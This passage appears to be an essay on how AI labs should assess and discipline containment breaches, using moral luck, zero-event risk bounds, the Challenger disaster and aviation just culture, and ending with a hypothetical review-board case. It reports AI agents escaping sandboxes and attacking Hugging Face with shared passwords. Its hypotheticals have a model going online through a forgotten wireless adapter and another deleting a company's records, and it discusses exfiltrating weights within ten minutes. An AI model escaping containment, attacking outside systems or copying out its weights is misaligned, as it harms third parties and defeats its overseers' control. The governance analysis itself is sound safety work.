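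Many people would reply that a penalty should be proportional to the harm. US law often follows this principle, punishing murder more heavily than attempted murder even if the victim survived only because they tripped as the gun went off. Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, argues that outcomes can affect how much blame a person deserves. On the other side, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should get a lighter sentence because an accident prevented the harm, when that criminal may be just as dangerous and wicked as one who succeeded. The Model Penal Code prescribes the same punishment for at least some offences whether or not the crime succeeds.

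One way to reconcile these views is to say that a successful murderer is responsible for more than a failed one, namely a death, but is no more blameworthy. In a lab, harm would then increase what the lab must repair, disclose and pay for, while an employee's penalty would be proportionate to the foreseeable risk the employee chose to take, not to the result.

The Control Principle is too strong to support this conclusion alone. Luck also affects people's circumstances and characters, and Nagel thought that applying the principle consistently would leave no one to blame for anything. A review body can rely on a more modest reason. Testers decide whether to open a connection before anyone knows the result, so a standard based on the result can't guide their decision.

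Outcomes provide some evidence about risk. Suppose a board thinks a certain kind of connection is equally likely to be low-risk, causing harm 1 per cent of the time, or high-risk, causing harm 20 per cent of the time. If one such connection causes harm, the probability that this kind is high-risk rises from 50 per cent to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent. If it causes no harm, the probability falls only to 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45 per cent. The board should revise its opinion sharply after a harmful outcome but only slightly after a single harmless one.

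### What harmless breaches show about the next one

In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from operators' errors and soon close. Others, which he calls latent conditions, come from designers and managers and may stay open for years. A harmless breach reveals a hole in one slice while the others still hold. Reason counts such events among the "free lessons" an organisation can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

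A lab with several harmless breaches behind it may think it has learned that they are safe. To see how much the record really shows, let p be the chance that a breach causes harm, and suppose the lab has had n breaches without any. If the breaches are independent and alike, the chance that all n would be harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

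(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the chance of harm is about 63 per cent after three harmless breaches, 26 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after 100. A lab would need 299 harmless breaches to bring the bound below 1 per cent. These are limits, not estimates of the danger. Three harmless breaches are too few to rule out a chance of harm as high as 63 per cent, but they are not evidence that harm is likely.

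Surgeons face the same problem when they have never had a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend estimating the upper bound on the complication's rate as 3 divided by the number of operations, if there have been more than 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death therefore can't exclude a death rate of 3 per cent.

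Breaches at AI labs are neither independent nor alike. About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared passwords and techniques, so statistically they are closer to one event than to 700. Ten breaches by last year's models are also weak evidence of what a more capable model would do with the same connection. Both problems usually make the true uncertainty greater than the formula's estimate. But if the lab has since repaired the barrier, the danger may be lower than the old record indicates.

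Some statisticians criticise the bound for being too cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that conservative bounds can backfire in later decisions and that it is better to use all the available information. If a lab has had three harmless breaches, and similar labs have recorded ten comparable ones, of which one did harm, pooling the records gives 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent. That is a more useful planning figure than the bound of 63 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, as would happen if a board multiplied the worst plausible chance of a breach by the worst plausible chance of harm.

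These criticisms are sound. The bound is a good answer to the claim that three harmless breaches prove a practice safe, but a lab deciding how much to spend on prevention should use a best estimate.

### How tolerated breaches become normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights and gradually came to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

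Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the warnings did not alarm people. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Other incidents seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually, damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A breach that does no visible harm is likely to be ambiguous in the same way.

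The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is "little comfort for the next". Vaughan disagreed, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Both may be right, since Feynman was describing the risk and Vaughan was describing what people believed about it. Her account should worry AI labs more, because it means that careful and honest staff can make the same mistake.

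Before the Challenger disaster, shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. By the formula above, the upper bound on the risk was then about 12 per cent per flight. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5 per cent, which is far below that bound. But 24 safe flights were too few to show how much lower the true risk was.

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after years of accepting damage from foam that came loose during launch. Vaughan, who worked on the official investigation, found that safety staff generally didn't hear about a problem unless engineers had already called it serious. A review body that sees only harmful breaches likewise doesn't hear about a containment problem until it has caused harm.

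*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in a similar way. Each release that passes without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards, and people who want to slow down have to prove there is a danger. OpenAI's decision of 27 June is consistent with this, as is AISI's continued reliance on a judgement about internet access that it made for weaker models.

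Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety information, which would indicate learning, or in response to competitors, which would indicate normalisation. All their historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often tolerated faults cause no harm. The argument justifies looking at harmless breaches, but it doesn't show that any particular lab is heading for a catastrophe.

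Reviewing every breach in which no harm is shown could leave investigators no time for the dangerous ones. *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. At an hour each, 20,000 episodes would take one person about 11 years of full-time work.

Aviation organisations sort reports to decide which to investigate fully. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of airlines, regulators and air traffic services, advises them to choose the most severe cases or those with the most to teach. In one year, Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports from controllers and thoroughly investigated the 40 to 50 in which aircraft had come too close together, about one report in 20. An AI lab could similarly give priority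 to breaches that reached an outside system, left only one barrier standing or repeated an earlier one. It could count the others and examine a sample. The lab would have to record every breach, but it could judge one without a full inquiry.

A stricter approach might also make tests less realistic, since agents need some freedom to act as real attackers would. A lab can grant that freedom beforehand. If the test plan allows an agent to download tools from the internet, doing so is not a breach. But the plan may become outdated during a long run. Daniel Alabi, an engineer quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), wants testers to reassess whether a task should continue whenever the agent gains new capabilities. Approval has to be quick, or researchers under pressure will stop asking for it.

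### Hidden harm and the fear of punishment

Investigators who find no harm may have missed it. Anthropic's first search overlooked one of its four incidents, and at least two of the victims had noticed nothing. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) notes that more cases involving OpenAI's agents came to light in September, including an attack on a software repository. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the details of the outside investigation scary but its limits "terrifying". Some harm also takes time to appear, since a thief can use a copied password months later.

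A record of breaches with no known harm is less reassuring if some harm goes undetected. If investigators detect only half of all harmful breaches, the formula gives an upper bound on the share of breaches with detected harm, and the bound on the share with any harm is twice as high. For ten apparently harmless breaches, the bound rises from 26 to 52 per cent.

Labs therefore need people to report breaches, and staff who expect punishment may keep quiet. Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers who report incidents within 72 hours, and GAIN records that reports rose from 15 to 980 a year. The protection probably helped, but the new system also made it an offence not to report, so the protection alone doesn't explain the increase.

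American aviation shows that a regulator can find a violation without punishing it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation can avoid the penalty, but the finding that the pilot broke the rules still stands. When the regulator does impose a penalty, it considers, among other factors, the danger to others that the person should have foreseen.

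Reason rejects a complete amnesty, because colleagues lose trust in a system that ignores obvious recklessness. He recommends a "just culture", in which people can report most errors without fear but know which conduct will lead to discipline. In his foreword to GAIN's guide, he estimates that only about 10 per cent of the actions contributing to bad events are judged culpable.

He illustrates the difference with three aircraft technicians who all miss the same crack. One uses the proper stand and bright lights. Another saves effort by walking under the aircraft with a torch. The third also uses a torch, but only because the stand is broken, there are no strong lights and the aircraft is about to leave. Although the result is the same, only the second clearly deserves discipline. The third also broke the procedure, but the company had made it impossible to follow.

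GAIN therefore recommends basing discipline on the risk a person knowingly took, rather than on the outcome or the mere fact that they broke a rule. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter from safety researcher Sidney Dekker's book on the subject, questions whether anyone can reliably tell a wilful violation from an honest mistake. The distinction is hard to make, but judging by outcomes instead would make discipline depend on luck. A lab can reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, putting the employee's peers on the board and treating doubtful cases as mistakes.

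### A board case

Suppose a lab keeps a model in a locked room, on a machine with no network connection. On a Friday evening, 30 hours into an experiment, the model stops because a data file it needs is missing. The rules require the researcher in charge to ask the containment officer, whose staff will scan the file and bring it in on a disk, probably on Monday. The researcher knows this but wants to finish. She plugs the machine into a live network socket, downloads the file for the model and unplugs the cable ten minutes later. The firewall logs show her download and no other traffic, so nothing from the model appears to have left. On Saturday morning she tells the containment officer what she did.

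The board starts with the boundary. A written rule prohibited any connection to an outside network. The researcher brought the file in across the boundary for the model, so this was a breach even though nothing went out. If she had plugged in the cable but downloaded nothing, she would have broken the rule without causing a breach. Her penalty should be about the same in either case, because she would have taken the same risk.

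She did not ask the containment officer, the only person who could authorise a connection. The board should find out whether she could have reached him on a Friday evening. If the lab had no way to get a decision out of hours, it should provide one, but being unable to reach him would not have given her permission to connect.

She understood the rule and broke it anyway, so the breach was deliberate. She did not want the model to get out, but if she realised that it might use the connection, she was reckless about that danger. Unlike Reason's third technician, she could have followed the procedure by waiting until Monday.

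To judge reach, the board considers what the model could have done in the ten minutes as well as what it did. At one command every ten seconds, it could have run 60 commands. The model's weights are also on the machine. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry 75 gigabytes in ten minutes, and RAND cautiously assumes that a thief might need no more than 100 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model, so the board can't assume that ten minutes was too short for a serious loss. Someone outside the researcher's team should compare the firewall logs, which the model could not edit, with the record of its commands.

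The breach is largely reversible because nothing seems to have left. If the model had sent out a message or a copy of its weights, unplugging the cable would not have brought them back. The lab can change the machine's passwords, wipe it and restore it from an earlier copy. It should also discard the results and repeat the experiment with a scanned file, so that the researcher does not keep what she broke the rule to get.

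Finally, she reported the breach herself within a day, before anyone had noticed it. The American aviation programme would not waive her penalty, because the violation was deliberate. The Danish rules might protect her, since the exceptions GAIN lists cover sabotage, accidents and substance abuse but not every deliberate violation. Because one containment breach can do irreversible damage, it seems best for prompt reporting to reduce the penalty for a deliberate breach but not cancel it.

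The board then has four possible responses:

- Correction is necessary whatever else it decides. The lab should remove the live socket and speed up the approval of files. But she did not break the rule because of the socket, so this is not enough.
- Retraining would achieve little, because she already knew the rule.
- Suspension fits a risk that she took knowingly. The board could bar her from contained systems for three months while she does other work.
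- Dismissal would be excessive for a first breach that she reported. It would be more appropriate if she had altered the logs, ignored an earlier warning or meant to release the model.

Before choosing, the board should ask her colleagues whether they have done the same. GAIN describes "yellow light" rules, which people are expected to break and which managers enforce only after an accident. If managers knew about earlier connections and did nothing, suspending one researcher would be unfair. In that case, the lab should warn her, tell all staff that it will enforce the rule from now on, and investigate the managers. If her conduct was unusual, correction and a three-month suspension seem right.

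### Four changes to the case

Suppose the researcher made an honest mistake because the socket was wrongly labelled as part of the lab's isolated network. There was still a breach, and the lab still has to check the logs and wipe the machine. But she did not know she was crossing the boundary, so the board should not suspend her. It should have the label corrected, and retrain her only if a competent colleague would have noticed the error.

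Some cases also fall between a deliberate act and an honest mistake. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver did not apply. If the researcher had suspected that the label was wrong and plugged in the cable without checking, a short suspension might be fair.

If the containment officer had approved the ten-minute connection in advance, there would be no breach and no reason to discipline her. If she had stayed connected for 20 minutes, the board would have to judge the last ten separately, because the approval would not have covered them. If an approved connection turns out badly, the board should examine the officer's decision, including what he knew about the model and what monitoring he required.

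The model might also have acted alone, for instance by finding a wireless adapter that somebody had forgotten to remove and using it to go online for ten minutes. This is a breach too, but suspension and dismissal are penalties for people. The board should halt every run of that model in a similar set-up until researchers have replayed the event and estimated how often it would recur. The lab may be running thousands of copies that would behave the same way, so one harmless outcome does little to show that the others are safe. In this case, retraining means changing the model's behaviour, and the board must separately decide who was responsible for the adapter.

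A board can rate such an event before it knows the full damage. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, puts three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk and emphasises that nobody had specifically authorised the models' actions.

Suppose the researcher acts exactly as she did in the original case, but the model uses the ten minutes to break into a small company's server and delete its customer records. The lab has to notify the company, help it recover, compensate it and check whether the law requires a report. It also has to stop similar experiments, because it now knows that the model will use an open connection to attack someone.

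None of this changes what the researcher knew on Friday evening. Her suspension should stay at three months unless the investigation shows that she knew the danger was greater, for example because she had been warned that this model probes networks. Board members may find it hard to ignore the damage once they have heard from the company that was harmed. The lab could ask some of them to judge her conduct from a file that omits the outcome, and have the others decide what the lab owes the company.
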